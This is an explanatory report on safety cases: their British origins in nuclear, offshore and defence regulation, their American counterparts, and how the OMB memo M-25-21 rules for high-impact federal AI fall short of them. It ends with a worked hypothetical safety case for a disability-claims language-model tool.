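# Safety case requirements for AI systems in US federal agencies

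## What a safety case is and where it came from

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and in the strictest regimes operation may not begin until a regulator has accepted it. Britain regulates nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms this way, and its armed forces, railways and chemical works use versions of the same method. In the United States the term is rare, and the main rules on how federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) do not call for safety cases. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued those rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They require minimum practices and an impact assessment for AI that weighs heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety, whereas a safety case would require an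 agency to argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use and setting.

The definition of a safety case that people in the field repeat most often comes from a British military standard, Def Stan 00-056. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, quotes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Every safety case is therefore limited to a particular use in a particular setting. An agency's good case for a chatbot that drafts letters for a clerk to check would not cover the same chatbot answering the public on its own.

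A safe system can still carry some risk. The ministry asks project teams to show that the risks they have identified are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", a British test that takes cost into account. Wilkinson (2002) explains in *Safety Cases* that the greater the risk, the more a regulator can reasonably expect an operator to spend on controlling it.

The ministry uses "safety case" to mean the whole body of argument and evidence rather than a single document. The project team builds it up from the first concept and maintains it through years of service. A shorter Safety Case Report summarises it at each milestone. The size of the case should match the complexity of the system and the risk, so a simple system may need only a few pages.

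### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015), written mainly for people who certify aircraft software, gives the standard structure of a safety case. The case consists of a claim about the system, evidence about its design and behaviour, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers cases about security and other properties. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument.

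Suppose a teacher wants to take a class skating on a frozen pond. The claim is that the ice will hold thirty children this afternoon. The evidence is a dozen drill holes, all showing at least 15 centimetres of ice, and a forecast below freezing. The argument is that ice this thick can hold far more than thirty children, that the holes represent the whole pond, and that the ice will not thin before evening. A defeater is that a stream enters under the north bank, where nobody drilled and moving water keeps the ice thin. The teacher can drill there, or rope off the bank and narrow the claim to the rest of the pond. The safety case would not justify skating next week or driving a car across the ice.

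In a real safety case, the top claim rests on smaller claims, and those on still smaller ones, down to things an engineer has measured or observed. The evidence strongly suggests that the top claim is true but can never prove it, if only because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the evidence is enough.

People go wrong in that judgement because they tend to look for facts that confirm what they already believe. As a remedy, Rushby suggests hunting for defeaters, which are plausible reasons why a step in the argument might fail. Reviewers propose defeaters for each step and check whether it stands up. Rushby likens these possible failures in the reasoning to hazards, which are ways for the machine to fail.

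### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

Accidents drove much of the history of safety cases. The 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). Rushby traces the nuclear industry's use of safety cases for plant design to the years after the fire. Their formal introduction is usually dated to 1965, including in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

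The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 barred everyone except the state's own Atomic Energy Authority from running a reactor without a site licence, and it obliged the minister to attach whatever conditions seemed necessary for safety. The Act's licensing sections do not contain the words "safety case"; the requirement comes from the licence conditions. Condition 23 of the present set requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). Licensees produce the safety case in stages. Under ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a company can obtain its licence early, but it needs a pre-construction safety report before it starts any building work that bears on nuclear safety, typically the first structural concrete.

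Outside the nuclear industry, the change began with a planned review by a government committee under Lord Robens. It reported in 1972 that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Wilkinson compares a rule that prescribes methods with one that sets a goal. A 1965 regulation on power presses forbade anyone to use a press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence every dangerous part of a machine securely, but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and how to fence them.

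In 1974, an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people, and in 1976 an accident at a chemical plant in Seveso, Italy, released dioxin. A European directive followed, and British regulations of 1984 required manufacturers to write a safety report on their own sites, covering the dangerous substances, the major accidents that could happen and the measures against them.

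Offshore oil remained outside these developments until 6 July 1988, when an explosion and a series of fires on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. The platform was already subject to regulations on operational safety, health and welfare, emergency procedures, and construction and survey (Barrell 1992). John Wakeham, the energy secretary, told Parliament that officials had inspected it regularly and found deficiencies, some of which had led to successful prosecutions of the operator, Occidental (Hansard 1990). Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, concluded that the regulatory system gave too little weight to auditing how Occidental managed safety. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that all was well, and the platform's workers and managers were not adequately trained for a major emergency.

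Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. In it, the operator would have to show that its safety management was adequate, that it had the major hazards under control, and that the crew had a temporary refuge and a way off the platform. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The operator would also regularly audit its own safety management, and the regulator would review those audits.

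Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the shift from one rigid set of rules, which inspectors enforced across the sector, to a system in which each operator had to identify the hazards on its own platforms and demonstrate that it could work safely. Cullen still expected some detailed rules to survive. The resulting regulations took effect on 31 May 1993, with a transitional period. After 30 November 1995, it would be unlawful to run an installation without an accepted safety case, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

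The word "structured" in the definition has a separate origin, in software. Rushby recounts that in the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for its emergency shutdown. Engineers realised they had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative style of earlier cases, so they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals. Long stretches of prose could still make the argument hard to find. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they had always needed to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to extract the reasoning, which was often convincing. Diagrams of claims and evidence came into use around that time.

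### What a safety case is not

A checklist sets out what an organisation must do, such as test the system, train the staff and keep a log, and an auditor can tick off each item. In a safety case, the organisation has to explain why these steps make this particular system safe enough. Kelly (2011) names two weaknesses of prescriptive rules: they leave out the reasons for their requirements, and developers know more about their products than regulators do.

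The contrast is not absolute, because an accepted offshore safety case is in effect a checklist that the operator wrote for itself. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator has accepted the case, the operator's description of its controls becomes binding, and the operator commits an offence if it departs from them. Safety cases can also encourage the box-ticking they were meant to prevent. Sujan and colleagues (2016) note the criticism, prominent since the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft, that poor safety cases did this and contributed to accidents.

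An impact assessment, such as the one M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, covers what a system is for, what data it uses and whom it may affect. Much of that material could serve as evidence in a safety case. But an official can complete an impact assessment whatever the findings, while a safety case is an argument for a conclusion and fails if the evidence does not support it.

A certificate of conformity is a declaration that a product meets a named standard. The safety case comes before the certificate. British defence projects submit their cases to obtain safety certificates, and ASEMS has them keep the approvals and rejections with the case. A certificate is also only as good as the standard behind it, because software can conform fully to a bad requirement. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty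 requirements for systems that run on software.

Federal agencies already issue security authorisations for their information systems. In each one, an official decides that a system may run despite the remaining risk of intrusion, data theft or disruption. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains, despite efforts to join them. A system can do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. For example, a tool that ranks disability claims could keep out every intruder and still turn away people who qualify.

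### The nearest American equivalents

US regulators rarely refer to safety cases. Medical devices are a partial exception. Sujan and colleagues cite a 2014 Food and Drug Administration document on infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body, as an example of interest in the method. In nuclear power and aviation, applicants do have to justify safety before use, but the justifications go by other names.

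The nearest equivalent to a safety case for a US nuclear plant is the safety analysis report, which a company submits to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission when it applies for a licence. As with a safety case, the applicant writes the report about its own plant, describing the design, setting limits on operation and analysing what would happen if equipment failed. The two differ in what the applicant must show. European regulators also use the name "safety analysis report", for a document in which, as ONR summarises it, the licensee demonstrates that the plant fulfils the relevant safety requirements. A British licensee must also argue explicitly that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and must justify any departure from good practice. ONR notes that the British approach differs from many regimes overseas. A safety analysis report therefore contains most of the evidence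 and analysis found in a safety case, but relies on the regulator's requirements for part of the argument.

In aviation, the counterpart is the applicant's showing of compliance for a type certificate, the approval of an aircraft design. As Rushby describes the process, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first sets the certification basis in consultation with the manufacturer. The basis consists of the regulations that apply and any special conditions, such as one for the Boeing 787 on protecting its data networks. The manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, its plan for satisfying everything in the basis, and must carry it out.

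Some of the regulations set goals, much as Robens wanted. The worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. A failure that could prevent safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen in the operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. For software, the FAA accepts compliance with the industry guideline DO-178C, which sets 71 objectives for the most critical code.

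So the manufacturer has to support a clear claim with a great deal of evidence, but does not have to supply the argument that connects them. DO-178C gives no explicit rationale for its methods. Rushby thinks that sound reasoning must have informed the committee that drafted it, and reports that Michael Holloway of NASA has been reconstructing that reasoning. A manufacturer that uses a different method does have to justify it, and the guideline lists an assurance case as one way to do so. Modern airliners have an excellent safety record under this system. But Rushby adds that "we do not really know why" the practices work, which makes it hard to tell how well they would work for new kinds of system.

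### How the idea reached AI

The first proposals to use safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, came in 2024 from Clymer and colleagues and from Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues describe how quickly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute adopted the idea. They object that much of the work bases its arguments on tests of a finished model, whereas established practice builds the safety case from the start of development. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026), from researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, maps 112 studies, several of them older works on safety arguments in general. It also applies its templates to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, a use much closer to the daily work of a federal agency.

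## What federal agencies must show today before using AI

OMB's M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies to every executive department and agency, including independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It covers AI that they build, buy or have a contractor run for them, but not AI inside national security systems. Its risk rules do not bind the intelligence agencies, though OMB encourages them to follow the minimum practices.

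No system is too simple to count as AI under the memo. The memo covers even a basic statistical model that learned from data, though not software that only follows rules people wrote. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) gives the example of a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tool that scores patients' care needs with logistic regression, a method much older than modern AI.

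The memo replaced M-24-10, which OMB had issued under President Biden in March 2024. M-24-10 had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. M-25-21 merged them into one, high-impact AI, and dropped election systems and many education tools from the list of uses presumed to be risky. Friedler and Selbst see two main changes: the new memo treats the subject more openly as risk regulation, and it gives less priority to bias and equity. Otherwise they find a striking degree of continuity. Both memos set minimum practices and tell agencies to stop using AI that does not meet them. (Friedler worked on the Biden memo.)

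### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for" a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to jobs, housing, credit and government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets such as classified information. AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision.

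The memo lists fifteen kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. Some involve physical danger, such as traffic control, moving robots, hazardous chemicals and medical diagnosis. Others involve the state's power over individuals, such as identifying criminal suspects, monitoring social media for law enforcement, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, detecting benefit fraud, and hiring or firing federal employees. The list also includes translation, if it directly informs an agency's decision.

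An agency can rebut the presumption. An official writes down why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the Chief AI Officer, who can overrule the finding and must give it to OMB on request. The agency also has to publish a summary. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) policy on AI governance provides for a review of these findings and lets a senior official override them.

Most of the disagreement is over the words "principal basis", which the memo does not define. According to a footnote, AI can form part of a decision in one of the listed categories without being a principal basis for it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported 110 uses that agencies had presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the data, told FedScoop that many agencies had relied on the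 phrase "principal basis", and called the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler said it would be much easier to decide whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

Federal hiring shows how much depends on the phrase. Hiring and pre-employment screening are on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. Yet the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If a future rule required safety cases only for high-impact AI, it would not cover these tools either.

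### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, OMB requires the agency to do seven things:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and prepare plans to mitigate the risks.
2. Complete an AI impact assessment before deployment.
3. Monitor the AI in use, through testing and periodic human review, for harm and for changes in the system, its data or its setting.
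4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe that limits the risk of significant harm.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal.
7. Let users and the public submit feedback, and take account of it.

Phrases such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate" soften several of these duties, including monitoring, fail-safes, appeals and feedback. The duties to test and to complete an assessment before deployment have no such qualifier.

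Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact AI function that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt, and a Chief AI Officer can waive individual practices. Agencies must also have a plan for taking a high-impact tool out of use if it performs poorly, and must stop using the tool if they cannot properly mitigate the risk.

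### The impact assessment, item by item

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants a tool that scores claims for signs of fraud and freezes payment on those with the highest scores. Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, and the score alone decides whether a payment stops, so this use is high-impact. The agency must complete a seven-part assessment before using the tool.

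The first part covers the tool's purpose and its expected benefit over the agency's existing process, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis. For example, the agency might estimate how much more fraud the tool would catch than its investigators do now. The second part covers data and the model's capability. The agency summarises the data used to design, train, test and run the tool, including how it was collected and prepared and why it suits the purpose. Where relevant, the summary must describe any information about groups that anti-discrimination law protects.

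The agency must next describe the potential effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the steps it plans to take against the harmful ones. Here, those effects would include honest claimants losing their income while someone checks a false alarm. The agency must also consider the effects of not using the AI. The memo gives little help with identifying privacy risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026), which audits agencies for Congress, found that OMB's guidance does not specify the known privacy risks that agencies should consider and fully addresses only two of the ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified.

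The fourth part is a schedule for reassessing the tool, with procedures for doing so after a significant modification. The fifth sets out direct costs and any expected savings.

The sixth part records an independent review by someone who works for the agency but took no part in developing the AI. The memo sets no other qualification for the reviewer. The reviewer must identify any concerns or gaps in the assessment, and their comments go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk.

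That official's signature is the seventh part. OMB tells agencies to let trained and accountable officials at the lowest appropriate level accept risk, and encourages agencies to choose people responsible for the results of the work. In the example, that official could be the manager of the anti-fraud programme, who knows the work well but has the most to gain from the tool.

The agency must keep the assessment up to date, but the memo does not require the agency to publish it. The public normally sees an entry in the agency's yearly inventory of AI uses instead.

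### When the agency cannot see inside the tool

Agencies often cannot examine the AI they use. Officials told GAO that they acquire AI as a service, with the vendor continually supplying capabilities and outputs. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in developing 72% of the fully deployed tools whose inventory entries disclose the developer.

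OMB requires an agency to test the AI even if it has no access to the code, model or data. The memo suggests that the agency either send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. For example, the benefits agency could see how the tool scores several thousand closed claims, for which investigators already know the answer.

Both methods give evidence of how the tool handles the cases tried, but less about unusual cases and none about why the tool gives the scores it does. The second also requires the agency to trust the vendor. A vendor that has the test claims could train the model on them, and the tool would then look better in later tests than it is in practice. In its procurement advice, OMB encourages agencies to check for this problem and to make sure that vendors do not rely on the test data. But that advice applies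 only "where practicable", as does its encouragement to document a tool's known limitations and the source of its training data.

The impact assessment must summarise the data used to train the model, and the memo provides no alternative for an agency that has never seen that data. The agency has to get the summary from the vendor or leave the assessment incomplete.

### Line by line against a safety case

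The table sets the memo's requirements beside the parts of a safety case.

| Part of a safety case | Nearest requirement in M-25-21 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use and setting | The AI's intended purpose | The agency need not set the limits of safe use |
| A claim that the system is safe enough | The expected benefit | There is no safety claim |
| A threshold for acceptable risk | None | The signing official decides each time |
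| Evidence | Tests, a data summary and an account of likely effects | Much the same material |
| An argument that the evidence establishes the claim | None | Nobody has to explain why the evidence is enough |
| A search for defeaters | A reviewer's list of concerns and gaps | Nobody has to resolve the concerns |
| A duty holder responsible for the case | The agency completes the assessment | Little difference |
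| Acceptance by a regulator, in the strictest regimes | The signature of an agency official | There is no approval from outside the agency |
| Upkeep throughout the system's life | Monitoring and periodic updates | Little difference on paper |
| No operation without an accepted case | No use without the minimum practices | The agency judges its own compliance |

The most important omission is an argument that the evidence justifies using the tool. For example, the fraud tool might have agreed with investigators on 94% of the closed claims, and the reviewer might have worried about claimants whose mental illness makes their paperwork erratic. The agency puts both facts in the file and the manager signs. The manager may have thought hard about whether 94% was good enough, whether last year's claims resemble next year's, and what to do about the reviewer's worry, but nobody had to write down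 that reasoning. The file would have been just as complete if the tool had agreed with investigators on only 70% of the claims.

The manager also had no threshold to apply. The memo's opening pages tell agencies to act when high-impact AI "is not performing at an appropriate level" but do not define that level. The comparison with existing processes concerns benefits, so a tool could do well on it by catching more fraud than the investigators, even if it also froze more honest people's payments. The agency would have to document that harm, but the memo sets no limit on it.

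OMB can ask for an agency's records, review its compliance and read its reports on waivers, but the agency does not need OMB's approval before it starts using an AI tool.

There is a good reason for some of this vagueness. Friedler and Selbst describe the two OMB memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn the broad principles of executive orders into steps that agencies can carry out. Such a memo has to be specific enough for agencies to follow and general enough to cover both detecting invasive bullfrogs and assessing veterans' suicide risk. No single limit on harm could suit both uses, which is a reason to leave the limit out of a government-wide memo. Each tool still needs a limit, and a safety case would set one for the setting in which the tool is used.

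The memo asks for some things that a traditional safety case does not, including appeals, public feedback and a comparison of costs. These have little place in a safety case for an oil platform, but they matter to someone whose benefits a computer has stopped. An agency could use its appeals process as evidence that it will catch and correct wrong decisions. M-25-21 also encourages agencies to develop their own practices, so an agency could start writing safety cases now.

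### What agencies had done by April 2026 and since

There is no government-wide count of the high-impact tools that met the minimum practices on 3 April 2026, or of those that agencies shut down because they did not meet them. The best substitute is the annual inventory that each agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence community must publish. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify their use of ordinary commercial software without describing each instance, but it told them to report every high-impact use individually.

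The 2025 inventories listed 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counted 445 of them, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The share was 16.5% in 2024, under the Biden memo's categories. For more than 85% of the deployed high-impact tools, the inventories lacked some of the required information about risk management. Agencies began publishing these inventories in January, so that figure partly describes the months before the deadline. Some agencies may also have done the work but left the field blank.

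Agencies had also struggled to meet M-24-10's deadline of 1 December 2024. An early count found 227 uses that affected rights or safety. OMB gave 206 of them extensions of up to a year, according to *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, a federal summary of the inventories. Agencies most often needed more time for practices such as independent evaluations and impact assessments.

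After the 2026 deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The VA had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, but did not say how many. Its inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information.

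Other agencies had gaps in their compliance or reporting. NASA told the outlet that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department had retired one high-impact use and gave no information about appeals for the two that remained. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact tool did not yet meet all the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither posted updated inventories nor answered the outlet's questions.

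Some agencies changed the label on a tool, which removed the duty to comply. The Energy Department decided that two uses at one of its laboratories, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, were not high-impact. That may well be correct, since a general office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Other changes are harder to judge. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their higher-risk label and eight had gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department.

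Agencies also apply the definition differently. Most of the compliance plans they published in 2025 adopted OMB's wording, but FedScoop found that their steps for deciding which uses it covered varied in complexity. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April 2026. In September its inspector general called for better classification of such uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

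The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that the department had by then filled in most of the missing risk information. But Customs and Border Protection removed the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. The inventory also showed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, although the January version had listed it as not yet deployed.

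The department retired four tools over the same period. One was ICE's Hurricane Score, in use since 2019, which rated how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. The inventory does not show whether the OMB memo contributed to these retirements, so they are not evidence that the duty to discontinue works. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded in October that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

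Inventories contain only what agencies choose to report. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration went further and checked the documentation behind five AI uses at the IRS. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that one had documents describing how staff had tested it, while the other four had no testing documentation. Managers said they had checked the data, but the inspector general found that they had not prioritised recording or standardising those checks. Five uses are too few to generalise from, but without records an outsider cannot tell whether staff tested a tool carefully or not at all.

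*IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS also had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI uses. The agency agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Staffing may be part of the problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that job cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support its AI tools or develop new ones. Writing safety cases would require more of the same expertise.

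## What an agency would have to claim and prove

A hypothetical example shows what a safety case would add to an impact assessment. An agency that pays disability benefits wants a large language model to read each new claim, with the medical records attached, and recommend approval or denial. A human officer makes the decision. All figures about the agency and the tool are also invented.

The real agency closest to the imaginary one is the Social Security Administration (SSA), which processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). Eligibility is strict, and each claim goes through a complex, multi-step determination, as the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) explains. SSA's field offices check the non-medical conditions, while state agencies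 gather the medical evidence and make the initial decision, according to the National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026). In the imaginary agency, a single officer handles the whole decision. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes SSA's plan to improve an existing AI tool for this work, named Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation.

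### The claim and its limits

The top claim is that the process is acceptably safe for claimants when trained officers use version 4 of the tool to decide new claims from adults. The agency has to define "acceptably safe", or nobody could show the top claim to be false. It sets a limit of one clearly wrongful denial per 1,000 claims. A denial counts as clearly wrongful if three senior adjudicators, reading the file separately, would all have approved the claim. Reasonable officers disagree about many disability claims. For these close claims, the agency says only that officers with the tool do no worse than officers without it.

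The scope leaves out children, appeals, and reviews that could end someone's existing benefits. It also requires that the records be typed and in English and that no officer decide more than 12 claims a day. The safety case lapses if the vendor replaces the model.

Lee and colleagues at CSIRO sort the claims in AI safety cases into types, and the agency's top claim combines three of them. The limit of 1 in 1,000 is an absolute claim, which asserts outright that the system is acceptably safe. The comparison with unaided officers is a marginal claim, which asserts only that the system is at least as safe as something else. The conditions also make the top claim a constrained claim, because it holds only within stated boundaries. Another type, the capability-limited claim, relies on something the system cannot do, such as reach the internet.

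Five sub-claims support the top claim:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The tool seldom recommends denying someone who clearly qualifies | Its recommendations on thousands of randomly chosen closed claims, which the three adjudicators decide afresh without seeing the tool's answer or the original decision |
| Officers catch most of the tool's wrong recommendations | Trials in which the agency plants wrong recommendations and counts how many the officers accept |
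| The process does not unlawfully discriminate | Error rates for different groups, pairs of files that differ only in a detail such as the claimant's name, and a legal review |
| Medical records stay inside the agency's systems | Network tests, access logs, contract terms, and attempts by a security team to extract records |
| The agency finds and reverses wrongful denials quickly | Results and waiting times for appeals, and a random re-check of denials that nobody appealed |

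The agency has to explain why these five sub-claims are enough. Accurate recommendations and alert officers should keep wrongful denials rare, and quick correction should limit the damage from the rest. A count of wrongful denials would not reveal a data leak or a bias against one group, so those harms need their own sub-claims. Writing out the argument also shows that the table doesn't cover cases where an officer wrongly denies a claim the tool recommended approving. The agency therefore has to test the final decisions as well as the recommendations.

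The sub-claim about officers is hard to support. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes that evaluators count four outcomes separately: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct output, or refers an unclear case to someone else. A high rate of overruling would not by itself show vigilance, because the officers might be overruling correct outputs. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-evaluation tool that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before they see the AI's. That protects their independence, but the agency would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

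### Two defeaters

The panel of adjudicators sees only what is in the file. Some people who qualify have thin medical records because they could not afford to see a doctor. The tool would recommend denial, the officer and the panel would agree, and the test would record no error. To answer this defeater, the agency could pay for new medical examinations for a sample of claimants with thin files and see how many qualify. It could also narrow the claim by not using the tool on thin files.

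The other defeater is that officers may check recommendations carefully during a trial but become careless afterwards. Pressure to work faster is common in this field. *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) lists among SSA's achievements that examiners clear 13% more cases a week. An officer with a quota and a tool that is usually right has good reason to click "agree". The agency could plant wrong recommendations in everyday work without warning officers, and intercept them before any reaches a claimant. If officers accepted more than a set share of the planted errors, the sub-claim would fail, and the agency would have to cut the caseload or withdraw the tool.

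### How other industries decide what is safe enough

The limit of 1 in 1,000 also needs a justification. The best-known limits are in aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. Each such failure should have an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and about one in 100,000 for one that significantly reduces safety margins.

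British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s arrived at the one-in-a-billion figure by a rough calculation. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of those came from the design of the aircraft's systems. That gave a target of one in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion flight hours.

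The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it have had an acceptable record in service. But a manufacturer cannot rely on the number alone. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be, and a low calculated probability does not excuse a failure that experience shows can happen. The imaginary agency could likewise start from the present rate of clear wrongful denials, decide what rate the public should tolerate, and divide that rate among the ways the tool and the officers can fail.

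Nuclear regulators turned a general safety principle into goals they could calculate. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recounts that for decades the government licensed reactors without directly addressing the question "how safe is safe enough?" The commission set out to answer it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its 1986 policy says that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and measures this against two numerical goals. For an average person living near the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

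Deaths among people living near any one plant are hard to predict, so the NRC's staff use substitute measures based on the plant itself. A reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years. The commission decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, and it uses the goals mainly to judge its own regulations. Under Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules, applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). A federal agency with an AI tool would be in much the same position as those applicants, because no one has set a risk limit for the tool. Whoever accepts the agency's safety case would have to judge the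 limit it proposes as well as the evidence.

Britain's duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable requires more than meeting a numerical target. An operator has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second officer could re-read the 50,000 denials a year with the thinnest medical records, at $60 each, or $3 million in total. If the check caught 500 wrongful denials, preventing each one would cost $6,000, probably less than the claimant would lose in a year, and the agency could hardly refuse. If it caught five, preventing each one would cost $600,000, and the agency would have a good argument for spending the money elsewhere.

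American radiation rules contain a similar phrase, "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove it but leave the exposure limits unchanged, as Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported. Licensees would still have to stay within the limits, but would no longer have that instruction to reduce exposure further.

### What testing can show

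Suppose the agency puts 3,000 claims through the whole process, including both the tool and the officer, and the panel finds no clear wrongful denials. The true rate may still be above zero. If each claim has a probability *p* of ending in a clear wrongful denial, the chance that *n* claims produce none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

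With 3,000 clean cases, the agency can support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of wrongful denials. At 2 million claims a year, that rate would mean 2,000 people wrongly denied. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 2,000. To lower the limit to 20 people a year, the agency would need 300,000 clean cases. If each of the three adjudicators spent an hour on each file, the work would occupy about 500 people for a year.

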